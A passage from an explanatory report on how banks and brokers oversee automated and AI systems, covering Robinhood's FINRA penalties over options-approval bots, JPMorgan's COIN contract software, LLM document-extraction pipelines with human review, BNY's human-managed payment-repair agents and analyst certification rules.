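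As a result, Robinhood approved thousands of customers who did not meet its own criteria or whose accounts contained red flags. FINRA's announcement does not give the total number of approvals, so readers cannot calculate an error rate. According to Financial Advisor's *Robinhood's Lucrative Options Trading Platform Attracts Mounting Scrutiny*, Massachusetts had already complained that the firm let more than 48,000 customers in that state trade options although they had little or no investment experience. Robinhood replied that many of them never traded options, that a human oversaw the automated system, and that staff made "manual spot checks" afterwards.

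That defence describes human-on-the-loop oversight, which was not what the rule called for. By the time an employee spot-checks an account, the customer may have been trading for weeks. The firm also cannot count on complaints to reveal wrongful approvals, because these customers got what they asked for and, unlike people refused credit by software, have little reason to object.

### Identity checks that nobody followed up

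FINRA made a similar finding about how Robinhood verified its customers' identities. From June 2016 to November 2018, the firm approved more than 5.5 million new accounts with a largely automated identification system. The system received alerts about possible fraud, such as when an applicant gave a dead person's Social Security number, but it "overrode" them and approved the applications without any review. Robinhood opened more than 90,000 flagged accounts this way.

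An override is normally a person's decision to replace the machine's output, but in this case the software cancelled a warning that should have gone to a person. The options bots had missed contradictions, whereas the identity system had already flagged the suspicious cases, so the firm only needed someone to review them.

Reviewing each of the 90,000 flagged accounts for 15 minutes would have taken 22,500 hours, or about five full-time employees over the two and a half years. The flagged accounts were less than 2% of the total, and reviewing all 5.5 million at the same pace would have taken about 300 employees. FINRA's published findings do not show how many of the flagged accounts were fraudulent. Some probably belonged to honest customers who had mistyped a digit, and a reviewer could have cleared those quickly.

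### The penalty and the changes

FINRA fined Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay about $12.6 million in restitution, plus interest. This was FINRA's largest financial penalty at the time, but it covered much more than the automated approval of options accounts. Robinhood had also given millions of customers false or misleading information, suffered serious outages in March 2020 and failed to report tens of thousands of complaints.

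Nearly all of the restitution went to customers who lost money through misleading information (more than $7 million) or the outages (more than $5 million), which left little or nothing for people whom the bots should have rejected. FINRA may have had no practical way to calculate those people's losses, since a customer who was unsuited to options could still have made money on them. Either way, the size of the penalty is a poor measure of the harm the missing principals caused. FINRA also described a customer who took his own life in June 2020. Robinhood had shown him an inaccurate negative cash balance, and FINRA cited his death in connection with the misleading information but did not link it to the approval bots.

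Under the settlement, Robinhood had to hire an outside consultant, and an officer had to certify in writing that the firm had stopped making the false statements. The consultant reviewed the procedures for approving options accounts, among other things, and recommended changes. California also imposed a $200,000 penalty in April 2023 and gave the firm a year to attest that it had followed the consultant's recommendations or had measures at least as effective. The South Carolina Attorney General issued a similar order, *In the Matter of Robinhood Financial LLC* (2023), that December.

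Some of the changes came before the settlement. The table lists those that the California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation dates.

| Date | Change at Robinhood | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Monthly review of all options customers for inconsistent information | Checking approvals afterwards |
| December 2020 | Telephone support begins | Serving customers |
| May 2021 | Weekly inspection of options accounts, with downgrades for those outside the criteria | Checking approvals afterwards |
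| June 2021 | Only licensed representatives answer questions about options, margin loans and shares | Serving customers |
| October 2021 | Telephone support at all hours, for all subjects | Serving customers |
| July 2022 | Chat support at all hours, for all subjects | Serving customers |

The new staff mostly serve customers. Robinhood needed them because it had underestimated how many support staff it would require in 2020 and had answered many customers with automated or bulk emails. It told customers to expect a reply within one to three days but did not always reply in that time. By 2023 it said it was consistently meeting its 30-minute target for calling people back.

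The monthly and weekly reviews are closer to oversight, but both took place after approval, and the order does not make clear how much of the work employees did and how much software did. Neither FINRA's announcement nor California's order describes what the consultant recommended about options, so it is unclear whether a principal now reads every application or only the doubtful ones. FINRA enforced the duty to supervise approvals, but the public record does not show how many decisions moved from software back to people.

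FINRA faulted Robinhood's identity checks again in 2025, when it fined two Robinhood firms $26 million for a range of violations, including opening thousands of accounts without reasonably verifying customers' identities. FINRA's announcement gives no dates for those accounts, and at least one of the other violations went back to January 2021, so the finding does not prove that the 2021 repairs failed.

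### Would principals have decided better?

FINRA did not test this. A test would have required giving principals a sample of the applications without the bots' decisions and comparing the results. The nearest thing to a comparison is Fidelity, a much larger broker that had qualified people approve options accounts and still got into trouble with the same regulators.

Fidelity's software screened electronic applications and then passed them to reviewers. The Massachusetts Securities Division's *Consent Order* (2023) describes a team of about 51 in Covington, Kentucky, all of whom had passed the supervisors' examination. Fidelity expected some of them to review at least 300 electronic applications an hour, or 12 seconds each. Others had a target of 50 an hour. Some reviewers of paper applications had a target of 12 an hour, or five minutes each.

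The reviewers could open a customer's earlier applications, but Fidelity did not require them to. Since 2016, its written policy had told them to watch for customers who kept reapplying with higher income or more experience, but the firm did not enforce it. As a result, the reviewers missed the same sort of repeat applications that Robinhood's bots had missed. In its earlier *Administrative Complaint* against Fidelity, the Massachusetts Securities Division alleged that one customer's stated occupation changed from "Scientist" to "CEO" less than a day after a refusal, that another customer gave his occupation as "Job", and that 11 applications came from one account in a week. According to the complaint, the reviewers approved these accounts at levels that Fidelity had just denied them.

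Fidelity paid Massachusetts $750,000 and neither admitted nor denied the findings. It also paid FINRA $900,000, according to FX News Group's *FINRA fines Fidelity Brokerage for flaws in approving customers to trade options*. That settlement covered approvals of applicants under 19. Fidelity required a year of investment experience, counted only from age 18, so nobody under 19 could qualify. Its software still sent these applicants to principals for review in batches if they claimed a year's experience, and some were approved.

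The comparison is rough because the two firms had different customers and criteria, and the regulators published no error rate for either. Still, it gives good reason to doubt that adding principals would have been enough at Robinhood. A principal with 12 seconds and a single form has little chance of finding a contradiction with last week's form. She may miss it because she trusts the software's screening, which is automation bias, or because she has no time to look. With a few minutes and both forms, she could call the customer to ask about a discrepancy, such as an income that doubled within a week, which the bots could not do.

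FINRA has not treated automation itself as an offence. Its review of brokers' options approvals, which ran from August 2021 to August 2025, found that some firms used only manual review, some relied almost entirely on software and some combined the two. FINRA made no new rules, but it asked firms with automated approval to consider whether a person reads an application that a customer resubmits after a refusal, and whether they make such customers wait. The review led to four enforcement actions. FINRA also fined Webull, another online broker, $3 million in 2023 over an automated system similar to Robinhood's. *FINRA's 3 Million Dollar Fine Against Webull*, by the law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary, reports that Webull had approved some 2,500 customers under 21 to trade spreads.

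Fidelity fixed its process largely with more software. In February 2021 it added an automated check that a customer's claimed experience is possible at their age, and it later limited each account to two electronic applications in 60 days. It also tightened its verification of customers who report large changes in their finances or experience. The age check simply compares two numbers, and it should catch the under-19s whom qualified principals had been approving in batches.

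## JPMorgan's contract-reading software and the review of loan documents

JPMorgan Chase began using a program called COIN, short for Contract Intelligence, in June 2016 to read its loan agreements with companies. There is no public evidence that the bank handed legal work to COIN and later put people back to check it, although people often cite it as such a case.

In *Redefining the Financial Services Industry*, a letter in JPMorgan Chase's annual report for 2016, chief operating officer Matt Zames wrote that COIN used unsupervised machine learning, which finds patterns in data without examples that people have labelled. He said it could extract 150 attributes from each of 12,000 commercial credit agreements a year. He did not list the attributes, but a typical set would include the interest margin, the repayment dates and the financial ratios that the borrower must maintain. *JP Morgan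 COIN* (2018), a Harvard student essay, argues that such agreements suit software because they vary less than merger contracts, for example.

Zames wrote that about 80% of the bank's loan-servicing errors came from misinterpreted contracts. Servicing means running a loan after the parties sign it, such as billing interest and collecting repayments. If an employee records a margin of 2.25% instead of 2.50% on a $200 million loan, the bank undercharges the borrower by $500,000 a year. According to *JPMorgan Marshals An Army Of Developers To Automate Finance*, a Bloomberg report reprinted by FA Magazine, COIN's designers said it had reduced such mistakes, but they gave no figures.

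### What the 360,000 hours measure

The best-known number about COIN spread from that Bloomberg report of 28 February 2017, which ThinkAdvisor (2017) also republished. Bloomberg reported that before COIN, interpreting the agreements had "consumed 360,000 hours of work each year by lawyers and loan officers". Zames more cautiously compared the software's few seconds with "as many as 360,000 hours per year under manual review". The figure is therefore an upper estimate of the work the old method required, not a measured saving.

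The 360,000-hour figure may have come from multiplication rather than timesheets. Divided among 12,000 contracts, it is exactly 30 hours each, or 12 minutes for each of the 150 attributes. That is believable for a long contract. Real records would seldom divide so evenly, though rounding could also explain it.

To calculate the saving, the bank would have to subtract from the 360,000 hours the time people still spent checking and correcting COIN's output and maintaining the software, which it has not published. ABA Journal's headline, *JPMorgan Chase uses tech to save 360,000 hours of annual work*, soon presented the whole total as a saving, and The Star's *JPMorgan marshals an army of developers to automate high finance* attributed all of it to lawyers. Baily and Kane (2025), in *AI in the Finance Sector*, also treated the total as a saving, but noted that it was about 0.07% of all the hours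 worked at the bank, which had some 250,000 employees. That is roughly 180 people working full time.

### The missing reversal

Neither Zames nor Bloomberg said who, if anyone, checked what COIN extracted, so lawyers may have checked every attribute from the start, a sample, or none. Dana Deasy, the bank's chief information officer, described automation to Bloomberg as "freeing people to work on higher-value things". Some lawyers and loan officers may therefore have moved to other work, but Deasy was talking about back-office automation in general and did not mention how the bank reviewed contracts.

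A reversal would need at least a failure, an order or an announcement, and there is no public sign of any of these. The student essay advised the bank not to write off human analysis yet, but it contains no information about what JPMorgan did afterwards. On the public evidence, COIN fits none of the three routes to human review. The bank may have included people in the process from the start, but nobody outside the bank can confirm this.

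JPMorgan's more recent statements point towards fewer human checks, at least in a different kind of work. In *Commercial & Investment Bank* (2026), Rohrbaugh and Petno, the two heads of that division, wrote that AI had allowed it to screen more than twice as many transactions with half as many manual checks. That is less than a quarter as many checks per transaction as before.

### How large banks read loan documents now

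JPMorgan's staff now have LLM Suite, a general tool based on large language models. Rohrbaugh and Petno say more than 65,000 people in the commercial and investment bank use it, and Tearsheet reports that employees can ask it questions about specific documents. A loan officer could ask which events allow the bank to demand early repayment, then read the clause herself before acting on the answer. LeMagIT (2026) reported in September that JPMorgan had about a thousand uses of AI, of which only 5% had a "significant" impact. It is not clear whether COIN is still in use.

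Wells Fargo has described a project closer to what COIN did. The bank re-underwrote (reassessed) old loans using 15 years of archived documents. Its chief information officer, Chintan Mehta, told VentureBeat in 2025 that separate AI agents retrieved the documents, extracted their contents, matched the data to the bank's records and did the calculations. A person reviewed the final output. Wells Fargo lets its customer assistant, Fargo, answer routine requests with no human in the loop, so it evidently chooses how to oversee AI based on the task.

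A reviewer who sees only the final output of such a chain has difficulty spotting early errors. If the extraction agent reads the wrong repayment schedule, the later agents calculate correctly from a wrong number, and the result may look reasonable. To find the mistake, the reviewer would have to trace the result back to the contract. Mehta did not explain how far back the reviewers went.

An AI agent at TD, a Canadian bank, works through mortgage files and saves 15 hours per decision, according to American Banker's *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions*. Brad Leimer, a consultant and former head of innovation at Santander, thought this was a good first use of agents, partly because the documents are fairly standard. He added that a human still needs to be accountable for the final decision.

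These banks do not describe removing people from document review and then restoring them. The consultancy KPMG advises commercial lenders to do nearly the opposite, starting with human quality review and expanding automation as they gain evidence of accuracy. A bank that follows this advice will have fewer people checking each year and will need a sound way to decide which fields no longer need human review.

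### From a contract to a checked field

Suppose a bank lends $200 million to a packaging company. The loan file contains a 180-page agreement, two amendments and a scanned letter about fees, and the bank wants to extract 150 data fields from it.

Software first turns the scanned pages into text, keeps the rows of each table together and joins the amendments to the agreement they change. Credit agreements are hard to process at this stage because their information is scattered across sections that refer to one another (*KG-QAGen*, 2025). A borrower's interest margin might depend on a ratio defined in section 1, a rule in section 2 and a table at the back.

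Some systems give a language model the whole contract, while others give it only the passages that look relevant. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, Gun (2026) of Carnegie Mellon University used the second method to search US companies' annual reports for loan covenants, which are financial limits that borrowers promise to respect. Keyword rules selected a median of 12% of each document's text. This saves computing time, but the model can't find covenants in the text the rules leave out.

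The model then fills in a fixed form that defines each field. For the highest permitted ratio of debt to earnings, it might return 4.00. It must also copy the sentence that supports the answer, and ordinary software searches the file for that sentence. Gun's pipeline dropped any answer whose quotation it could not find. This check removes invented quotations but not misunderstood ones. *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses* (2026), which covers a system at the German central bank, also warns that a criterion can be "correct for the wrong reasons". For example, the model might take 4.00 from a table of interest rates when the covenant happens to have the same number. The answer would become wrong if an amendment changed only one of those two numbers.

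Next, the system gives each field a confidence score. It can use the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, ask the model to rate its answer, or run several models and count how many agree. A score of 0.95 is accurate only if about 95% of the fields with that score are correct, so the bank has to test the scores on contracts that people have already read.

The system also checks the fields against each other. If the loan totals $200 million but the system has extracted portions of $120 million and $70 million, either a number is wrong or a portion is missing. No confidence score should override that check. Databricks describes a product by the consultancy EY that keeps such rules in an engine separate from the AI, so a bank can change a rule without changing the model. The automation company UiPath proposes that agents compare the extracted data with several other systems and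 flag discrepancies for people. Both companies are selling something, but these checks are long-standing and sensible banking practice.

Fields that fail a check or score below a threshold go to a loan officer for human-in-the-loop review. She sees the value next to the highlighted passage and accepts it, corrects it or marks the field as absent from the contract. The remaining fields go into the loan system without anyone reading them, which is called straight-through processing.

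Finally, the system records each correction, with the old value, the new value and the reason. If forty corrections in a month all concern amendments, that suggests a fault in the step that joins amendments to agreements, which engineers can then repair. But the record covers only the fields that someone reviewed, so it cannot reveal errors in the others.

### Finding 18,000 errors among 1.8 million fields

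This example uses COIN's published volumes, but the accuracy and the review results below are invented. If the software reads 12,000 contracts with 150 fields each, it extracts 1.8 million fields. At 99% accuracy, 18,000 of them would be wrong, an average of 1.5 per contract. If the errors were independent, only 22% of contracts (0.99 to the power of 150) would have no errors, and more than 9,300 contracts would have at least one.

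People at the bank review the 180,000 fields with the lowest confidence scores, 10% of the total. At two minutes per field, this takes 6,000 hours, or a year's work for three to four employees. For simplicity, the example assumes that reviewers correct every error they see, which real reviewers do not.

| Illustrative case | Errors in the reviewed 10% | Errors left | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
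| No review | None | 18,000 | 99.0% |
| Scores are good: 80% of errors have low scores | 14,400 | 3,600 | 99.8% |
| Scores carry no information | 1,800 | 16,200 | 99.1% |
| Model is confidently wrong: 2% of errors have low scores | 360 | 17,640 | 99.02% |

The same 6,000 hours of review remove four fifths of the errors when the scores are good and almost none when the model is confidently wrong. In the second case, the bank would do better to review fields at random. With good scores, about one in 12 fields in the reviewers' queue is wrong, so they have a reason to pay attention. When the model is confidently wrong, only one in 500 is wrong, and reviewers might reasonably conclude that the system is excellent.

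An average also doesn't show where the errors are. If the software got the same field wrong in all 12,000 contracts, perhaps the interest charged on late payments, and the other 149 fields right, it would still be 99.3% accurate.

### When every model makes the same mistake

A model is likely to be confidently wrong when the text it receives is clear but is the wrong text. In the packaging company's file, the original agreement sets the maximum ratio at 4.00 and the second amendment lowers it to 3.50. If the software fails to attach the amendment, the model quotes the 4.00 limit correctly, and nothing in the text it received shows that the limit has changed. A loan officer who saw only the highlighted sentence would also approve the 4.00 figure.

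Using several models does not solve this, as Gun shows with algebra. Suppose the correct value is Y, all models share an error c, and models a and b also make errors of their own, e(a) and e(b). Their answers are Y + c + e(a) and Y + c + e(b). Subtracting one from the other leaves e(a) − e(b), so the shared error cancels out. In the packaging example, Y is 3.50 and c is 0.50, so two models with no errors of their own would agree on the wrong answer, 4.00.

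Gun had four open-weight models read the same selected passages from 15,600 annual reports filed between 2000 and 2025 and flag the reports that stated a numerical covenant. When Gun counted only the main body of each report, every model flagged about one report in five. Adding the loan contracts attached to some reports raised each model's share by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points but changed the disagreement between any two models by at most 0.3 points. Checking only for disagreement would therefore hardly have revealed that the models had all been missing the same covenants.

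To find out what the four models still missed, Gun had other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, read 420 of the reports in full. When all four had flagged a covenant, they were right in 138 of 140 cases. When all four had found none, about 5% of the reports did state one. Shared rules, rather than passages the models overlooked, caused all 16 misses in the main sample. For example, some rules left out the relevant passage or rejected a limit written as a formula. Gun estimates that all four models missed the covenant in one in eight of the reports that stated one.

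This applies only partly to a bank. Companies' annual reports differ from a bank's loan files, language models checked the answers, and the 5% falls to about 1% under a narrower definition of a covenant. But banks' pipelines have the same kinds of shared rules, and "no covenant found" is especially hard to review because it comes with no passage to check.

A bank can look for these errors by having people check a random sample of the fields that would otherwise skip review, which number 1.62 million in the example above. A sample of 1,000 should contain about two errors if the confidence scores are good, and about 11 if the model gives its errors high confidence scores. At the 12 minutes per field implied by JPMorgan's old estimate, checking the sample would take 200 hours. Reviewers need the complete file, including amendments, because the software may have selected the wrong passages.

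### How often the models are wrong

The 99% in the example is high compared with the results of published tests. The test closest to COIN's task comes from Onit, which sells legal software. In *A Few Good Clauses*, published in May, Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) asked six models to extract 26 fields from each of 24 public contracts. At least two lawyers had read each contract, and their 508 answers served as the answer key. The table shows four of the models.

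| Model | Answers given that were wrong | Lawyers' answers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Olava Extract (Onit's own) | 19% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 22% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31% | 10% |

GPT-5.4 missed the fewest answers but gave the most wrong ones, which would mean more work for a reviewer. Results varied widely by field. Onit's model was almost perfect at naming the parties and the governing law, but poor at stating how often payments fall due. Most other models also did badly on payment frequency, and Lincoln and colleagues suspect that the contracts are ambiguous there. The test was small, each model read each contract once, and the company that ran the test also made the winning model. Some answers, such as the contract's name, had to match the key exactly.

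Vals AI's *CorpFin* (2026) tests newer models on credit agreements. As of 12 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 ranked first with 73% of questions right, followed by Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 with about 72% each. Vals AI has described a test set of 858 questions, which it wrote with financial analysts and lawyers, about 43 agreements that are often more than 200 pages long. The test counts refusals and hedged answers as wrong. A bank would ideally send hedged answers to a person, so the 27% marked wrong for Claude Opus 5 overstates how many errors would go unnoticed.

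Vals has retired this test as saturated, although the top score was only 73%. The investment firm a16z, which has a stake in Vals, explains that the test no longer distinguished between models. The leading models may all fail on the same hard questions, or some of the official answers may be wrong.

Experts do not always agree on the right answer either. Gun reports that two specialists judged whether replacement text kept the meaning of 100 quotations from company filings and disagreed on 17. In *From Prompt to Variable* (2026), two AI judges from different developers gave the same verdict on 86% of 700 records extracted from filings. Part of any measured error rate is therefore disagreement about how to interpret the document or the question.

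A bank that tunes its software to its own standard contracts may do much better than these tests suggest. But the regional bank in the FSB's examples reported only "over 80%" accuracy in extracting financial data, and at that level it makes little sense to review just the least certain 10% of fields. If 19% of the 1.8 million fields were wrong, there would be 342,000 errors. Even if all 180,000 reviewed fields contained errors and reviewers corrected every one, 162,000 would remain. A bank with such a system would need people to read most of the fields, and the software would save them time mainly by finding the right page.

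## BNY's payment-repair agents and their human managers

BNY, the trading name of Bank of New York Mellon, is mainly a custody bank, which holds securities for other institutions and handles their trades and payments. It has described human approval as part of its AI agents' work since it first publicised them in mid-2025, whereas JPMorgan never explained who checked its contract software. No public evidence suggests that an error or a regulator's order led BNY to add people, so it appears to have included them from the start.

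Most of the detail comes from a case study that Microsoft published in May 2026. Microsoft sells BNY cloud computing and AI tools, so it has a reason to present the project as a success. BNY moves $2.5 trillion a day, and according to the case study, the fear behind the design is that one misrouted payment "can freeze a billion-dollar transfer".

### What a digital employee is

BNY uses the term "digital employee" for a bundle of AI agents that has its own login and a human manager, who assigns its tasks and reviews its output. Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* explains that an ordinary agent performs one specific task, while a digital employee can combine several agents that run "autonomously or semi-autonomously". Each digital employee also has an email address, an avatar and an employee number in the staff directory. The underlying models come from several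 developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the bank's staff and agents use them through an internal platform called Eliza.

An agent's login matters more than its avatar. With its own account, an agent can open only the systems that account permits, and the bank can tell from its records which changes the agent made and which a person made. Separate accounts also let the bank apply maker-checker to the agent's corrections.

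BNY began with two types of agent, one that repaired code and one that validated payment instructions. It assigned each copy to a narrowly defined team so that no copy had access to too much information, according to Finextra's *BNY to give AI-powered 'digital employees' their own emails*. If someone tricked a copy into misusing its access, the damage would be limited to what that team's systems allow.

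A proposed agent must also pass through sixteen steps of review boards, compliance checks and model risk evaluations before the bank uses it. *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward*, by the research firm Forrester, calls the burden of restricted access, constant monitoring and detailed logs a "trust tax" on agents in regulated work. Forrester worked with BNY for months to produce its case study, so it is not a fully independent observer either.

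### One payment from error to approval

BNY's payments staff used to fix thousands of missing country codes, malformed addresses and garbled routing details by hand every day. The bank first tried robotic process automation, in which a program follows a script through each screen as a clerk would. The scripts kept failing on BNY's mix of old and new systems. Rachel Lewis, a manager in the bank's operations division, told Microsoft that maintaining the scripts left people "effectively doing two jobs instead of one". Her team and BNY's engineers built the first payments digital employee in spring 2025.

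Suppose a company asks BNY to pay $85,000 to a supplier at 14 Station Road, York, and leaves the country code blank. The bank's software can't send the payment, so it goes into a queue for repair. The agent reads the address and queries a mapping service, because there are Yorks in the United Kingdom, South Africa and Western Australia. The street and postcode will often show which one is meant. The agent fills in the code for the United Kingdom, validates it and submits the corrected payment to a person for review.

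Microsoft does not explain how the agent validates the code. WindPress's *Banking on change*, which seems to reproduce an earlier version of the case study, adds that the agent checks the code against anti-money-laundering requirements. This is plausible because banks check payments to some countries more strictly than payments to others.

Robin Vince, BNY's chief executive, calls the bank's digital employees autonomous agents, but he said at a conference in November 2025 that human employees review their work, according to ABA Banking Journal's *From process efficiency to 'digital employees'* (2025). This is a human-in-the-loop arrangement, in which the agents complete the intermediate steps alone and a person controls the last one.

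No published account describes what the reviewer sees. She would need at least the original instruction and the proposed correction, and preferably some information the agent did not use. For example, the receiving bank's identifier code includes two letters for its country. If the agent chose the United Kingdom but the code shows a bank in Australia, she has a reason to ask the client, although the agent may still be right because many companies hold accounts abroad. If she sees only "York" and "United Kingdom", she may approve the payment because the English York is the one she knows.

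A second digital employee handles clients' questions about payments. When a fund manager in Hong Kong emails at 2 a.m. New York time to ask why a transfer has not settled, the agent judges how urgent the message is, collects records from several systems and drafts a reply. A human manager reviews the draft before it goes out.

### Code repair

The code-repair agents work much the same way. According to HR Grapevine (2025), an agent finds a flaw in the bank's software, writes a patch and submits it to a manager for approval. Fast Company's *A look at how this bank is leading the AI workforce revolution* (2025) confirms that the agent can install the patch only after a human manager approves it.

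A patch is harder to review than a country code, because a change that fixes one program can break another that depends on it. But engineers can test a patch before installing it and can often undo it afterwards, which is not true of a payment that has left the bank.

AI wrote roughly 40% of BNY's code by April 2026, according to PYMNTS's *BNY’s AI Strategy Signals a New Era of Platform Banking* (2026). Engineers using AI tools, rather than digital employees, presumably produced much of that code, and BNY has not said whether the same approval rule covers it.

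### What the numbers measure

The number of digital employees at BNY grew quickly in 2025 and then almost stopped growing. CNBC reported a total of 134 in February 2026 (Picker and Shah, 2026, *Digital employees, AI bootcamps*).

| Date | Digital employees | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Dozens | Finextra |
| October 2025 | More than 100 | Axios |
| February 2026 | 134 | Picker and Shah |
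| April 2026 | Roughly 140 | PYMNTS |
| May 2026 | Nearly 140 | Microsoft |

The latest published count of BNY's digital employees still seems to be about 140. Microsoft reported in May that BNY planned to add more. The count is a poor measure of how much work the agents do, because one digital employee may do a single narrow task while another does many. Briefly's *BNY's CEO on the firm's newest crop of managers*, a summary of a Business Insider interview with Vince, says each digital employee has roughly two dozen skills.

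The count also leaves out most of the bank's AI. BNY had 117 "AI solutions" in use at the end of September 2025, according to American Banker's *BNY moves quickly to adopt AI solutions, platforms*, and around 220 by April 2026. More than a third of employees have built their own agent on Eliza, for jobs such as summarising risk reports. BNY promises that every digital employee reports to a human manager, but outsiders cannot learn from this who reviews the output of these other tools.

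Lewis told Microsoft that payment validations that once took five or six minutes now clear in under 30 seconds. It is not clear whether that time includes the human review. If it does, either the review is very short or Lewis was describing only the simplest cases. Forrester reports that the agents identify problems with stuck transactions "in minutes instead of hours", which must refer to a different measurement or kind of case.

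Microsoft also reports that open payment investigations fell by nearly 80%. An investigation is open while staff are trying to find out what is wrong with a payment, so the number open depends on how many begin each day and how long each one lasts. If 1,000 begin each day and each lasts five days, 5,000 are open at any time. If each lasts one day instead, 1,000 are open, a drop of 80%, even though the same number of payments go wrong. The drop is good news for clients whose money was stuck, but it does not show that the agents make fewer mistakes than people did.

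BNY's staff may also have contributed to the drop. Some who used to repair payments now look for patterns in the faulty instructions and show clients how their data compares with others'. If a client starts filling in country codes properly, its payments no longer need repair.

No outsider has published a measurement of any of this. The most useful missing figure is the share of the agents' corrections that are wrong before review, followed by the share of those errors that reviewers catch. BNY must have at least some of this information, since it records whether reviewers approve each correction. Vince told analysts in July 2026 that the bank also does not "break out the very specific economic numbers" for AI, according to Benzinga's *Bank of New York Mellon Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

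### When the human check is the slowest step

If a person must approve every payment, the process can't run faster than its reviewers. BNY can run more copies of an agent when the queue grows, but the same reviewers still have to check the results. In an invented example, 3,000 payments a day need repair, each repair used to take a clerk five and a half minutes, and a clerk or reviewer spends seven hours a day on this work.

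| Illustrative case | Human time per payment | Hours of human work a day | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks repair every payment | 5.5 minutes | 275 | 39 |
| Agent repairs, reviewer repeats all the work | 5.5 minutes | 275 | 39 |
| Agent repairs, reviewer checks the evidence | 2 minutes | 100 | 14 |
| Agent repairs, reviewer glances at the result | 30 seconds | 25 | 4 |

The table leaves out the agent's speed because the bank's saving depends on how long the reviewer spends. Whether the agent takes 30 seconds or three makes little difference. A manager who wants a bigger saving will therefore want shorter reviews, and at some point the reviewer is only clicking a button. If the agent is right 98% of the time, one payment in 50 is wrong, and a reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each will see an error about every 25 minutes. Such short reviews and infrequent errors are likely to cause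 automation bias.

Waiting for a reviewer adds to the delay. Lewis told Picker and Shah that a digital employee "works 24/7", but a correction it finishes at 2 a.m. has to wait until a reviewer is at work. BNY's offices in Asia and Europe could cover the New York night, though the bank has not said whether they do. Microsoft says that with the enquiry agent, replies that once took days now go out the same day. The agent probably needs only minutes to write a draft, so much of the remaining time may be spent in the reviewer's queue.

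BNY addresses this problem mainly by keeping each task narrow. A reviewer can check one country code much faster than an entire payment, and she learns the few ways it can be wrong. Managers also have a live dashboard that shows the volume processed, the time taken, the transactions missed and whether reviewers approved the results.

According to Microsoft, the dashboard helped reveal that reviewers were returning some of the payments agent's responses that were not wrong, because the reviewers were used to the way people had done the work before. The team dealt with this through "coaching, recalibration, retraining", as it would with a new hire. Microsoft does not make clear whether the team retrained the agent, the reviewers or both.

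Rejecting correct responses is the opposite of automation bias, and it is mildly reassuring because it shows that BNY's reviewers do reject some responses. But needless rejections further delay the slowest step, so the bank has good reason to discourage them, though it has to avoid teaching reviewers that a rejection is a nuisance. The team that judged the responses correct also seems to have run the agent, so it would naturally want them approved.

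The bank could also stop reviewing every correction and move to human-on-the-loop oversight. Vince told analysts in April 2026 that the bank aimed to use AI for "reducing manual touch points" and strengthening controls that year, according to Benzinga's *Full Transcript* (2026). He did not say whether approvals count as touch points. BNY has not announced an end to approval for any task. In October, PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) still described a manager reviewing each draft reply, though it took this from Microsoft's May case study.

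Some payments specialists would advise BNY to keep the approvals. Jagdeep Sahota, founder of the consultancy Luminary Advisors, told an industry panel that he would "hold back" for now on models that decide independently to move money. Nacha, which runs the rules for the US network that carries most payrolls, reported his remarks in *How AI is Integrated into Modernized Payment Models* (2026).

### One manager for nine digital employees

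In February 2026 Lewis, the head of payment operations, oversaw nine digital employees and thousands of people. She cannot have read more than a tiny fraction of what the digital employees produced. At the hypothetical volume above, reviewing just one type of repair would take 25 hours a day, even with the quickest reviews.

BNY's phrase "human manager" covers two jobs. Reviewers approve individual payments, which is human-in-the-loop oversight. A senior manager such as Lewis decides what the agents may do, monitors the totals and is accountable for the results, which is closer to human-in-command. One person can do the second job for nine agents without reviewing each payment if the agents' tasks are narrow and similar. It would be harder if their tasks were unrelated. BNY has not published a limit on the number of agents per manager.

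Her view of the agents also depends on the reviewers below her. An error they catch appears on the dashboard as a rejected correction, but if they approve everything without looking, the agent appears to make no errors. She could check for this by having someone review a random sample of approved payments again, or by adding a few deliberately wrong corrections to the queue and counting how many the reviewers reject. BNY may run such checks, but it has not described any.

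Michael Demissie, BNY's head of applied AI, told Forrester that every action is "fully auditable" and that the system logs the agent's rationale. Investigators can use these logs to reconstruct which address the agent read and which code it entered. The rationale may be less reliable, because a language model can write a sensible explanation that doesn't match how it reached its answer.

In the longer run, good review depends on people who can recognize a bad payment. BNY's current reviewers may have learned to do so by repairing payments themselves, but fewer people now do that work. People did some of the digital employees' jobs a year earlier, according to Picker and Shah, and BNY expects to need far fewer staff for routine processing. InvestmentNews' *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees' and AI agents* (2026) reports that the bank's total workforce fell from about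 53,400 in 2023 to 48,100 by early 2026. BNY does not attribute the decline to AI alone, and says it hires three times as many early-career staff as it did three years ago. It has not said whether any of them learn to repair a payment by hand.

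## Stock research by analysts, by AI and by both

A reviewer at BNY can quickly check an AI agent's country code against the client's instruction. An analyst reviewing an AI's draft about a company's prospects can't check it this way, because next year's profit isn't known yet. Banks have nevertheless begun to use AI to gather data for stock research and draft the reports, which US rules require a person to sign.

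### What the analyst signs

A bank's research analyst follows a group of listed companies, usually in one industry, and writes reports about them for investors. In a typical report, she forecasts a company's earnings per share, sets a target price (what she expects one share to cost in twelve months) and recommends buying, holding or selling. The rest of the report explains her reasoning.

Banks often want business from the companies their analysts write about, which gives the analysts a reason to write favorably. During the dot-com boom, some analysts publicly praised shares that they ridiculed in private emails. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) responded in 2003 with *Regulation Analyst Certification* (Regulation AC), which requires a research report to include the analyst's statement that it accurately reflects her personal views. She must also disclose whether she received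 pay connected with her recommendation.

Software cannot make this statement because the text of the rule, which FindLaw reproduces, defines a research analyst as a "natural person" primarily responsible for preparing the report's content. The duty to certify applies even if the firm removes all analysts' names from the report, according to FindLaw's *SEC Adopts Final Rule Relating to Analyst Certification*. Junior analysts who help with a report but are not primarily responsible for its content don't have to certify it. An AI system that writes a first draft is in much the same position, and the senior analyst is responsible for the work of both.

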